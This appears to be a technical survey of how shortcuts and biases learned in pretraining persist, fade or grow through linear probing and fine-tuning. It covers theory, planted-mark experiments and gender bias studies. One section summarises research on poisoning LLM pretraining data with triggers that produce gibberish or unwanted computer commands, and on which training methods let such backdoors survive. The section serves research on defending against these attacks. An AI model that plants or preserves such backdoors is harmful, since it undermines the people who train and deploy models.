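For example, pretraining might have merged shape and background into one number, h = shape + 1.5 × background. In studio photographs background is 0, so h is ±1 and a probe that starts from zero learns a weight of 1. A landbird on water then has h = −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so the probe labels it a waterbird, the same error as before. An encoder that kept shape and background in separate coordinates would avoid this error, because the probe would put no weight on background. The max-margin preference for strong features, by contrast, operates only when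 the shortcut is present in the target data.

Training the encoder as well does not remove the cue's effect on a linear encoder. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, give the gradient of the squared loss with respect to B, which for one example is

2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

Multiplying this by a direction u that is perpendicular to x gives zero. So if u is perpendicular to every target input, fine-tuning doesn't change Bu, and its effect on the score changes only because v changes. But a deep nonlinear encoder uses the same weights to process birds and water, so training on birds alone can strengthen or weaken its response to water.

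### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues used this gradient to explain why fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar data. In a process they call feature distortion, fine-tuning changes the features along the directions present in the fine-tuning data and leaves the others unchanged. The classifier adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

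Suppose the correct score is shape + plumage, and a good encoder outputs h = b₁ × shape + b₂ × plumage with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The classifier predicts the score as v × h. The target photographs are silhouettes, so plumage is always 0. A linear probe learns v = 1, which also weights plumage correctly. Fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Since b₂ is still 1, plumage now has a weight of about 0.79 in the score instead of the correct 1.

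The main theorem in "Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" covers two-layer linear networks whose fine-tuning data leave some directions unseen. If the pretrained features are perfect, the error on data that include those directions stays above zero throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping cannot remove it. The lower bound on the error grows with φ, where φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, v₀ is the classifier's starting weights and v* the correct ones. A random or zero start usually makes φ large. The paper therefore recommends fitting a linear probe first, then fine-tuning the whole network from there. With perfect features, this provably keeps the error at zero.

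The theory assumes that the pretrained features are good, which is in doubt when an encoder may carry a shortcut. The same equations apply if the second input is a background that should have no effect. With b₂ = 1.5, a linear probe gives the background a contribution of 1.5, and fine-tuning from v = 0 reduces it to 1.5 × 0.79 = 1.18. Starting from v = 2, however, fine-tuning ends at v ≈ 1.82, which increases the contribution to 2.73. Distortion can therefore weaken or strengthen a shortcut, depending on the new classifier's starting weights. A method that protects good features from distortion will also protect a shortcut. For example, fitting the probe first leaves the contribution at 1.5, because the probe already fits the target data and there is no error left to change the encoder.

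### Tests of probing before fine-tuning

In 2022, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested their prediction on ten image datasets with a shift between training and test conditions, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

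The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. Consistent with the theory, fine-tuning did better on the two sets that closely resembled the training data, and on shifted animal photographs (71% against 66%) when the encoder was older and had weaker features.

The feature measurements support the theorem less well. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the representation by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and the features of the shifted images clearly change. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those images share many directions with the training set, but it means a real encoder's response to an unfamiliar cue is unlikely to stay fixed during fine-tuning. The experiments also measured accuracy under a shift, not reliance on any particular shortcut.

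Later results for the remedy are mixed. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) tested it in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and each party then adapts the model. Probing first consistently beat the other adaptation methods and reduced distortion.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a case where probing before fine-tuning only delays the distortion of pretrained features. They gave a small nonlinear network 20 correct pretrained features and trained it on a task that needed one more. The distortion eventually became comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The probe had adjusted the weights on the 20 old features to make up for the missing one. Once fine-tuning began to learn the new feature,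 those weights had to change again, and the old features changed with them. This problem does not arise in the earlier proof because it assumes that no feature is missing.

Two other methods kept the old features almost intact in the same experiment: training the output layer much faster than the encoder, and penalising movement away from the pretrained encoder weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues had found the reverse on their animal photographs, where probing first did better than either method. The toy network was built so that every pretrained feature was worth keeping, which favours methods that preserve features. If one of the 20 pretrained features had been a shortcut, these methods would presumably have preserved it too.

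### Fine-tuning on biased target data

When the shortcut is correlated with the label in the target data, fine-tuning can also change how well the representation encodes the core feature. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) studied when fine-tuning improves this encoding. They evaluated the representation by retraining the last layer on data without the correlation, a common fix that works only if the encoder still encodes the core feature.

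In their model, the label is a function of the core feature plus random noise of variance η_core². The spurious feature is a copy of the label plus noise of variance η_spu². Because each feature carries its own noise, using both predicts the training labels better than using either one. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature a share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the spurious feature the rest. If the core noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the spurious noise 0.2, the core feature's share is 0.8. If the two are swapped, it is 0.2. The retrained last layer then has to scale up a weak core signal, which also scales up the noise from the spurious feature.

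Ye and colleagues prove that when the core noise is smaller, the error after retraining approaches at most (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) times the best possible error, or 1.25 times in the example. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound that can reach 1 + η_core²/(2η_spu²) times the best possible error, or 3 times in the swapped example. The proofs start from random weights, so they cover how biased target data affect features but not what pretraining contributes.

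The experiments did start from ImageNet encoders. They set the core noise by flipping labels, and compared retraining the last layer after fine-tuning with retraining it on the untouched encoder. On Waterbirds with correct labels, fine-tuning improved accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds by 1.8 points. With 10% core noise, it lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points. Fine-tuning became harmful at 6% core noise, just above the dataset's 5% spurious noise, as the theory predicts. On CelebA, fine-tuning still helped slightly at 10% core noise.

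One remedy, freeze-then-train, keeps part of the pretrained representation fixed. Without using labels, the builder finds the directions along which the target photographs' representations vary most, then freezes an encoder that outputs the features along those directions. A second copy of the encoder supplies the remaining features and learns from the labels as usual. In the linear model, if the frozen part is large enough to include the core signal, the error after retraining converges to the best possible value at almost any noise level.

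With 10% core noise on Waterbirds, this method scored 92.4% on the worse background, against 87.6% for standard fine-tuning. With correct labels, it scored 94.5%, against 95.0% for fine-tuning. Freezing everything and using labels only for the last layer scored 93.1% at 10% noise, so the unchanged ImageNet features account for most of the benefit there. The method also depends on the final retraining step, because high-variance directions can include the background, and the last layer can learn to ignore it only from data without the correlation.

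### Pretraining as a discount on familiar features

The max-margin analysis showed how an encoder can make a feature cheap for a linear probe by giving it a large scale. Pretraining can have a similar effect when the whole network is trained. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive it for diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own separate path through two layers. The network's overall weight on feature d is

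β_d = v_d⁺w_d⁺ − v_d⁻w_d⁻

where the w's are first-layer weights, the v's are second-layer weights, and the two products allow β_d to be positive or negative. Three quantities describe how the builder initialises the network:

- c_PT = w⁺w⁻ + v⁺v⁻ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining.
- λ_PT = (w⁺w⁻ − v⁺v⁻)/c_PT lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the first layer starts out larger.
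- γ_FT is the size to which the builder resets the second-layer weights before fine-tuning.

After pretraining, the builder also balances the positive and negative paths so that every β_d is back at zero. What carries over is the size of the first-layer weights. Let β̂_PT,d be the weight that feature d had at the end of pretraining. Theorem 4.1 in the paper states that, among all weights that fit the target data exactly, gradient descent with very small steps selects those with the smallest total Σ q_{k_d}(β_d), where

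q_k(z) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)]

√k_d = 2c_PT(1 + λ_PT)(1 + √(1 + (β̂_PT,d/c_PT)²)) + γ_FT²

Here z is the new weight on a feature and q_k(z) is the penalty for giving it that weight. k_d depends on how much pretraining used the feature, and a larger k_d lowers the penalty.

When c_PT = 0.01, λ_PT = 0 and γ_FT = 0, a feature with a pretrained weight of 1 has √k ≈ 2.02, and giving it a weight of 1 in the new task adds a penalty of about 0.23. A feature that pretraining did not use has √k = 0.04, and the same weight adds a penalty of about 1.81. If the two features always agree in the target data, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. The total penalty is then lowest when they share the weight in proportion to √k, which gives the pretrained feature 98% of it. With γ_FT = 10, the two penalties are 0.0049 and 0.0050, and the pretrained feature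 gets only slightly more than half of the weight.

Anguita and colleagues divide the possible settings into four regimes. They call a regime rich if training favours solutions that use few features, and lazy if training spreads weight over many.

| Regime | Typical settings | What fine-tuning minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ_PT near −1, γ_FT near 0 | The sum of the sizes of the weights |
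| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c_PT near 0, λ_PT near 1 | The sum of β_d² divided by the size of the pretrained weight |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Very large c_PT or γ_FT | The sum of squared weights |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate values | A mixture that favours few features, especially familiar ones |

They also prove that a network cannot have both the strongest bias toward familiar features and the strongest bias toward using few features. They then pretrained a deep image network on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy, although the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent.

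The paper doesn't study spurious features, so applying it to them is an inference. Because its mathematics treats all features alike, a shortcut that pretraining used should get the same discount as a useful feature. Unlike in the linear classifier of Salman and colleagues, a feature that is absent from the target data ends with no weight, because the builder resets every β_d to zero. A shortcut therefore returns in this model only if it helps to fit the target data.

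### Keeping the pretrained predictions

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study the same kind of network without the reset, so fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights β⁰. They analyse the limit in which the two layers are equally large. Among weights that fit the target data, fine-tuning then favours those with the smallest total of these costs:

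- |β_d| for a feature that had no weight after pretraining
- |β_d| − sign(β⁰_d)·β_d for a feature that had one

The second penalty is zero if the feature keeps its sign and 2|β_d| if the sign reverses. So, to a first approximation, an inherited feature of any size adds no penalty if it keeps its sign, and how strongly pretraining used it does not matter.

Suppose pretraining gave background a positive weight and shape none, and the only target example is a waterbird on water, which should score 1. Using background carries a penalty of 0 and using shape a penalty of 1, so fine-tuning uses background. Adding one waterbird on land makes fine-tuning use shape instead, because only a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background fits both examples.

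Their first theorem generalises this to many features. If the labels contain no noise, fine-tuning recovers the correct weights exactly, and so removes every irrelevant inherited feature, once the number of examples exceeds a constant times

s + f₀ + m·log(d) + log(1/δ)

Here s is the number of relevant features, f₀ the number of irrelevant features that pretraining used, m the number of relevant features that it missed or gave the wrong sign, d the total number of features, and δ the allowed probability of failure. Each irrelevant inherited feature increases the data required, but by far less than a relevant feature that the network has to find among all d.

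With noisy labels, the guarantee is weaker. If training stops at the right time, the network has found all the relevant features and added no new irrelevant ones, but inherited irrelevant features may remain. According to the paper, more data cannot in general remove them, because nothing in the training rule pushes their weights to exactly zero. The same theorem shows that the total error in the weights is at most proportional to σ√((s + f₀ + log(2/δ))/n), where σ measures the noise and n is the number of examples. The weight on an inherited irrelevant feature cannot exceed that error, so it must shrink as the target set grows.

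These theorems assume that the features vary independently in the target data. An irrelevant inherited feature is therefore like a background that appears equally often behind both kinds of bird. The theorems don't cover target data in which the shortcut still predicts the label.

### When a shortcut persists, fades or grows

A shortcut persists most easily when it is absent from the target data and the encoder maps it onto a feature that the new task needs. Training on the target labels then creates no pressure to separate the two, and adding more photographs of the same kind does not help. Methods that keep the encoder close to its pretrained state make the shortcut more likely to persist. If the encoder represents the shortcut separately, an old classifier that the builder keeps will retain its weight on the shortcut, while a new classifier that starts from zero never acquires any.

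The shortcut fades during fine-tuning if it varies independently of the label in the target data, there are enough examples to tell the features apart, and training lasts long enough to complete the correction. A linear probe can make the same correction only if the core feature and the shortcut remain distinguishable in the frozen representation. If h = shape + 1.5 × background, no probe weight v can separate the two, but fine-tuning can lower the coefficient of 1.5.

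If the shortcut predicts the target labels, reliance on it can grow during fine-tuning, particularly when the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature or was already learned in pretraining. This growth can come from the target data rather than be inherited from pretraining. In the two-coordinate case, suppose pretraining leaves weights of 0.5 on shape and 0.1 on background, and all target waterbirds are on water and all landbirds on land. Fine-tuning raises the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, so reliance on the background triples from 0.2 to 0.6. Training from zero weights would have produced a reliance of 1, so the pretrained weights reduced the final reliance here.

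## Experiments that plant an artificial mark in the pretraining images

Experimenters add an artificial mark to the pretraining images to test whether real encoders pass on a shortcut that is absent from the target images. They then build a classifier on the resulting encoder using unmarked target images, and compare it with a classifier built on an encoder pretrained without the mark.

### The traffic-sign experiment

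The design comes from computer security. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked whether someone could hide a harmful response, known as a backdoor, in a network that other people would download and adapt. They trained a network on photographs of American traffic signs, and added copies of some photographs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign and a random wrong label. The network classified 86.4% of ordinary signs correctly but only 1.3% of signs with the square. A network trained without these copies classified 82.0% of the signs with the square correctly.

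Gu and colleagues then adapted both networks to Swedish signs, using only unmarked photographs. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the three remaining layers from scratch. This resembles a linear probe, except that the new classifier has three layers instead of one.

| Signs used in pretraining | Accuracy on unmarked Swedish signs | Accuracy on marked Swedish signs | Fall |
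|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked only | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| Some marked | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

About 10.8 points of the fall are therefore inherited, but the inherited share varies a good deal between kinds of sign. With the square added to warning signs, the network with the backdoor lost 22.6 points and the network without the backdoor lost 17.3. On mandatory signs, the losses were 22.3 and 4.8 points.

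The larger average drop of 25% in the paper's abstract matches a version of the experiment in which Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that respond to the square. Accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%, 25.1 points below a network without the backdoor, and accuracy on unmarked signs fell to 68.3%.

These neurons form three groups in the last convolutional layer. They were active only when the square was present, and they responded to it in the Swedish network too. The retrained layers depended on these neurons even though the neurons had been inactive throughout the retraining, probably because those layers started with random weights. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the output of its input neuron, so if a neuron outputs zero on every target photograph, its outgoing weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. When the square activates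 the neuron, those weights push the scores in arbitrary directions. This is an inference from the training rule, but it would also explain why amplifying the neurons did more damage.

### The yellow square on ImageNet dogs

Salman and colleagues changed the design to study bias instead of attacks. They added a yellow square to a portion of ImageNet's dog photographs, such as 10%, and left the labels unchanged. Because 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, the square indicates that a picture shows a dog but not which kind. Keeping the labels correct leaves the dataset's other associations largely intact, whereas the wrong labels in the traffic-sign experiment taught the network to make mistakes.

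They pretrained a ResNet-18 on this dataset for 16 epochs, and another on the unmodified dataset as the control. For each target task, they replaced the last layer with a randomly initialised one and trained either that layer alone or the whole network. The target tasks came from a collection of eleven datasets, whose training sets range in size from 2,040 photographs of flowers to 75,750 of food. None of the target training data contained the square.

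Finally, they added the square to test photographs and measured the attack success rate, which is above zero even for the clean encoder. They ran each comparison five times and found the following pattern:

| Target training data | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | Reliance transfers consistently | Reliance transfers, but more weakly |
| Squares spread evenly across classes | Some reliance remains | Training removes the reliance |

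The first row confirms that a new classifier can inherit a response to a cue absent from its own training data. The square might affect the linear probe's predictions by activating features that the new task uses, or by activating otherwise inactive features whose weights are still random. In the first case, the square should push predictions towards much the same classes in every run, while in the second the favoured classes should change with the random starting weights. The attack success rate can't distinguish these cases because it counts every error equally.

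In a linear encoder, fine-tuning on photographs without the square would not change the encoder's response to the square. The weaker transfer under full fine-tuning suggests that a ResNet-18 behaves differently, probably because the same weights process squares and ordinary objects. The two methods used identical training settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much reliance on the square would remain after longer fine-tuning or at another learning rate.

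Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with several standard architectures, using CIFAR-10 as the target dataset. The square still affected linear probes on all of them, but after full fine-tuning, every other architecture was more resistant to it than ResNet-18. The main results may therefore overstate how much of a planted mark's effect usually survives full fine-tuning, although this check covered only one target dataset.

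### The frozen encoder was not entirely frozen

In the linear-probe condition, Salman and colleagues froze the encoder's weights but not its batch-normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from each internal feature, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The network keeps running estimates of both statistics, and these adjusted to the target photographs, which changed the representation even though the encoder's weights stayed fixed.

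Normalising a feature by its standard deviation in the target data, instead of in the pretraining data, could strengthen a planted cue. Suppose the planted square raises an internal feature by 1. If the feature had a standard deviation of 0.5 during pretraining, the normalised increase is 2. If its standard deviation in the target photographs is only 0.1, the increase becomes 10. If the feature varied more in the target data than in pretraining, the adjustment would weaken the cue.

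The clean encoder's statistics adjusted in the same way, so the comparison still shows that the square in the pretraining data caused the difference. However, the difference might be larger or smaller if the experimenters also froze the statistics.

### How often the mark appears

Adding the square to more dog photographs made the original ImageNet model more sensitive to it. After transfer, however, sensitivity was not clearly related to how many photographs had the square, and adding it to even a small share of them was enough to cause sensitivity.

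One possible explanation is that more marked photographs strengthen the original model's connection between the square and dogs without changing its features much. To use the square, the model needs features that respond to it and weights that connect those features to the dog classes. Many of those weights are in the last layer, which the builder discards, and only the features pass to the new classifier.

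Salman and colleagues conclude that the strength of the correlation between the square and the label does not affect sensitivity after transfer. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they varied only how many of the dog photographs had the square. Every photograph with the square showed a dog, so they did not vary how reliably the square indicated one. A square that also appeared on some cats might transfer differently.

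### Adding the mark to the target data

When the square appeared evenly across the target classes, full fine-tuning removed the model's reliance on it, but a linear probe still relied on it to some extent. Wang and Russakovsky, who fine-tuned their networks, likewise found that relatively minor changes to the target data could correct inherited bias.

A linear probe can fail in these experiments because the planted square may affect some photographs' representations differently from others'. Suppose a waterbird has the representation (1, 1) and a landbird (−1, −1), and the square adds 5 to the first number in close-ups and to the second in distant shots. The probe could ignore the square in close-ups by giving the first number no weight, or in distant shots by giving the second no weight, but doing both would leave it with no information about the bird. No choice of weights and constant classifies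 every bird correctly both with and without the square. Full fine-tuning can change the encoder so that the square adds less than 5.

This remedy requires the builder to know about the shortcut and have target examples that contain it. Researchers who planted a square can easily meet both requirements, but someone who downloads an encoder usually doesn't know which features to add to the examples.

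### Planted associations in language models

Security researchers have since tested whether planted associations survive the training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. These studies measure whether a response persists, not whether a new classifier inherits it, because the model keeps its output layer and produces text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes models that learned to respond to a trigger text with gibberish after 0.1% of their pretraining data was poisoned. After alignment training on clean data, they still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their responses were indistinguishable from those of clean models.

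Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed an association through three stages of clean training. They pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In 0.1% of that text, they linked a trigger to an unwanted computer command. One trigger was an ordinary string that could occur in a file path, and the other was a rare string of symbols. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. This table shows the share of test prompts on which it produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of planted document:

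| Trigger | After training on example answers | After training on preferred answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Models pretrained without the planted text never produced the command. The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds, which gives a much higher figure than counting single responses. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach it. The association persisted more strongly in larger models. For the ordinary string, the final figure was 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% with 1.7 billion.

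Rarity alone may not explain the gap between the two strings, because the ordinary string was part of the user's request, while the rare one appeared in a block of added context. But when Hu and colleagues inserted the rare string at a random position in the request, the figure was still only 12.5%.

Clean training can also disable a planted association. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during training on example answers, so that a trigger phrase led to harmful responses on over 90% of the prompts tested. Clean training on preferred answers then deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same collection, which teaches models to avoid harmful answers, and found almost no effect. This may be because the preference data directly discourage harmful answers but have little to do with computer commands, the response Hu and colleagues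 planted. The studies also planted their associations at different stages, so the cause is uncertain.

Whether a planted response survives fine-tuning also depends on which weights fine-tuning changes. In the robot-control models studied in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), the planted response succeeded 95.3% of the time after clean fine-tuning if it was in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes, and 10.8% of the time if it was in parts that change heavily. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning weakened standard planted triggers in encoders for graph data.

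Methods that protect a model's earlier abilities can also protect a planted response. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model on new tasks after it had learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the planted response to 67% and sentiment accuracy to 81%. Mixing clean sentiment examples into the new training data raised accuracy to 87.8% but restored the planted response to 100%. Freezing some parameters also preserved both sentiment accuracy and the planted response. These results fit the theoretical prediction that methods that keep useful pretrained features will also keep shortcuts.

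Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much planted text is needed to produce the response. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Planting 250 documents produced the response at every size, even though their share of the training text fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. Planting 100 documents did not produce it. These figures describe the pretrained models themselves, so they complement the yellow-square result on frequency, which concerns what remains after transfer.

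Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining on clean text and found that a planted response slowly faded. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier training, although the response started almost equally strong in each case. In one comparison, the response that faded faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. A test at a single point in training can therefore be misleading about which association lasts longer.

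### How accidental shortcuts differ

The yellow-square experiment shows that reliance on a planted cue can transfer, but it doesn't measure how strongly reliance on an accidental shortcut would transfer. Salman and colleagues point out that natural biases, such as reliance on image backgrounds, are usually subtler than a square in the corner.

A planted square looks nearly the same in every picture and has little in common with ordinary objects, so an encoder can develop neurons dedicated to it, as happened in the traffic-sign network. An accidental shortcut such as water may involve features that are also useful for the new task, such as texture and colour. These shared features are harder for a linear probe to ignore, and they stay active during training on the target data.

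*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) provides some evidence that this difference matters. The experiments used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce a "teacher" network's outputs on clean images. Students almost never responded to artificial triggers, even though their teachers did almost every time. But students did learn the association when it used features that ordinary images also activate. Distillation passes on the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so students can't learn a response that clean images never activate. A builder who reuses the encoder keeps its weights, which is how the yellow square could survive. The paper also reports that an association based on ordinary image features affected classifiers trained with 16 clean examples per class on a frozen CLIP encoder, which had learned from images paired with captions.

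Accidental shortcuts can also be as strong as planted ones in the original model. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) found ImageNet classes that a classifier would predict from the spurious feature even when the object was absent. But accidental shortcuts often appear in the target data too, where fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen them. Experiments with unmarked target data don't test either effect.

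The survival rates reported in security research are a poor guide to how often accidental shortcuts persist. Attackers choose triggers and planting methods that survive later training, and several of these papers introduce new methods because the effects of standard ones fade. Nobody selects accidental shortcuts for persistence, but pretraining may reinforce them across far more images than an attacker could alter.

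## Experiments that plant natural associations between people, gender and labels

Experimenters can also plant a shortcut by choosing which photographs go into the pretraining data, without editing any of them. If most of the old people in a collection of faces are men, an encoder pretrained on it can learn to treat signs of masculinity as signs of age. Such cues resemble accidental shortcuts more closely than a yellow square does. Salman and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, and Wang and Russakovsky ran a larger set with a different kind of encoder. Their findings differ on how easily fine-tuning removes the shortcut.

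### Dogs photographed with people

Some objects, such as skis, nearly always appear with people in photographs, so a network may fail to recognise them when nobody is using them. Salman and colleagues built an exaggerated case from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They pretrained one network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They pretrained a control network on the same task using photographs without people. They then adapted both networks using 485 new photographs of each animal, none with people, and compared their performance on test photographs with and without people.

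The network with biased pretraining remained highly sensitive to people, both with a linear probe and after full fine-tuning. This fits the theoretical case in which the encoder merges a shortcut with a feature the new task needs. Pretraining and the new task both involved telling cats from dogs, so pretraining probably produced a single "dog" signal that responded to people as well as dogs.

Before transfer, the control network also responded slightly to people, although it had never seen any in training. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the same photographs caused this. Therefore, only the part of a response that exceeds the control's counts as inherited.

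The exact strength of the planted association is uncertain. The main text of Salman and colleagues' paper describes a perfect association, but the appendix lists 1,000 cats with people and 1,000 dogs without them in the biased set. All four numbers for that set match those for the face experiment described next, so the appendix probably contains a copying error. The same table lists 1,000 cats but only 100 dogs in the control set. If that figure is right, the two encoders differed in more than the planted association.

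### Age and gender in faces

The task in the second experiment was to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Guessing that every man was old and every woman young would be right 80% of the time in the biased source data, compared with 50% in the control data.

| Training set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
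| Control source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

After training on women only, the network with the biased encoder was still more likely to label men as old and women as young. Adding men to the target data did not remove the effect. The direction of the difference between men and women varied with the share of men in the target data, so the comparison with the control encoder is needed here too. Salman and colleagues found that the network with the biased encoder was more sensitive to gender than the one with the control encoder for all three target sets, with both linear probes and full fine-tuning.

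The paper is inconsistent about which target set its main chart shows. The text and caption describe equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix, the chart shows the set with 20% men. Gender doesn't predict age in either set, because men make up the same share of the young and the old faces. The conclusion holds for both sets, since the appendix covers both. But if the main chart shows the set with 20% men, the network was adapted on only 2,000 men instead of 5,000, and the chart is weaker evidence of how much a fully balanced set reduces the reliance on gender.

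Full fine-tuning on evenly spread yellow squares had removed the reliance on the square, but equivalent fine-tuning did not remove the reliance on gender. This may be because hair, skin and facial shape carry information about both age and gender, so a network can't simply stop responding to them. Training may also have been too short. With 10,000 photographs, batches of 1,024 and 20 passes through the data, each network received only about 200 updates, and theory predicts that this kind of correction takes time.

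### An encoder trained to recognise gender

Wang and Russakovsky trained a biased encoder to tell men from women in CelebA, and three control encoders to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness. Because gender was the biased encoder's label, its training did not link gender to any of the attributes in the later tests; that link came from the target data. The experiment therefore tests whether an encoder that makes gender easy to read leads the new network to use gender more.

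The researchers fine-tuned every layer of each encoder on 1,024 photographs for each of 11 attributes. To choose the 11 from the 39 available, they excluded the three that the control encoders had learned and any that were very rare or very common, had inconsistent labels, or looked different on men and women. After fine-tuning, they measured the difference in each network's false positive rates between women and men, and checked whether it was larger with the gender encoder than with the most biased of the three controls.

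By this standard, pretraining on gender made a difference for four of the eleven attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Four attributes out of 11 is weak evidence by itself, because if all four encoders were equally biased, each would be worst on about three. The standard can also miss real effects, because the gender encoder has to exceed the worst control on each attribute. Stronger evidence comes from which attributes the gender encoder affected and how its effect changed with the amount of target data.

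### Correlation level and salience

Two properties of an attribute help to predict whether the gender encoder increases bias. Wang and Russakovsky define the correlation level as

correlation level = W / (W + M)

where W is the number of photographs of women with the attribute and M the number of photographs of men with it. If 1,000 photographs show blond hair and 800 of them are of women, the level is 80%. When a set has equal numbers of men and women, a level of 50% means that gender says nothing about the attribute.

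Salience describes how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on photographs in which gender and the attribute always coincided, then tested which of the two it had learned. A positive score means the network learned gender more readily than the attribute. Glasses are easy to learn, while a slightly open mouth is hard.

They measured each attribute at its natural correlation level and again in a subset of photographs selected to have a level of 80%. This gave 22 observations, which they analysed with a regression that allows for two observations of the same attribute being alike:

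| Property | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation level | 2.19 | 0.53 to 3.85 |
| Salience of gender relative to the attribute | 1.30 | 0.27 to 2.34 |

Both effects are positive, so the gender encoder added more bias when gender predicted the attribute well and when the attribute was hard to see. The two figures are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't show that correlation matters more. The intervals are also wide, as expected with 11 attributes.

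These results agree with the theory of linear classifiers, in which a classifier relies more on a spurious feature when the feature has a larger scale and correlates more strongly with the labels. Pretraining on gender should increase the scale of the gender feature, but a network benefits from using that feature only if it helps predict the target labels.

The evidence about correlation level is more direct than the evidence about salience, because the experimenters changed the correlation level by selecting photographs but only observed how salience varied between attributes. They did manipulate salience in a supplementary experiment on COCO, where they blurred the objects to make gender relatively easier to see or blurred the people to make it harder. The choice between a gender encoder and a control affected bias more when they blurred the objects.

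Salience also explains how pretraining can reduce reliance on a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained to tell dogs from cats when the animals' colour was correlated with the label. The network trained from scratch relied more on colour, while the one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the kind of animal. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so pretraining had already made the kind of animal an easy feature to use. An encoder pretrained on few images of cats and dogs might not reduce reliance on colour in the same way.

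### How much target data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned the gender encoder and a control on sets of 16 to about 130,000 photographs. For earrings, the two networks reached the same difference in false positive rates at around 512 photographs. For bags under the eyes, which correlate more strongly with gender and are harder to see, this took around 4,096.

Earrings were also one of the four attributes on which the gender encoder ranked worst at 1,024 photographs. If the two curves had already met at 512, the gender encoder's excess at 1,024 must have been small, which is another reason to be cautious about the count of four.

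Convergence means that the choice of encoder no longer matters, but the resulting network can still be biased. If gender predicts the attribute in the target data, both networks may come to rely on gender equally, and the remaining bias then comes from that data.

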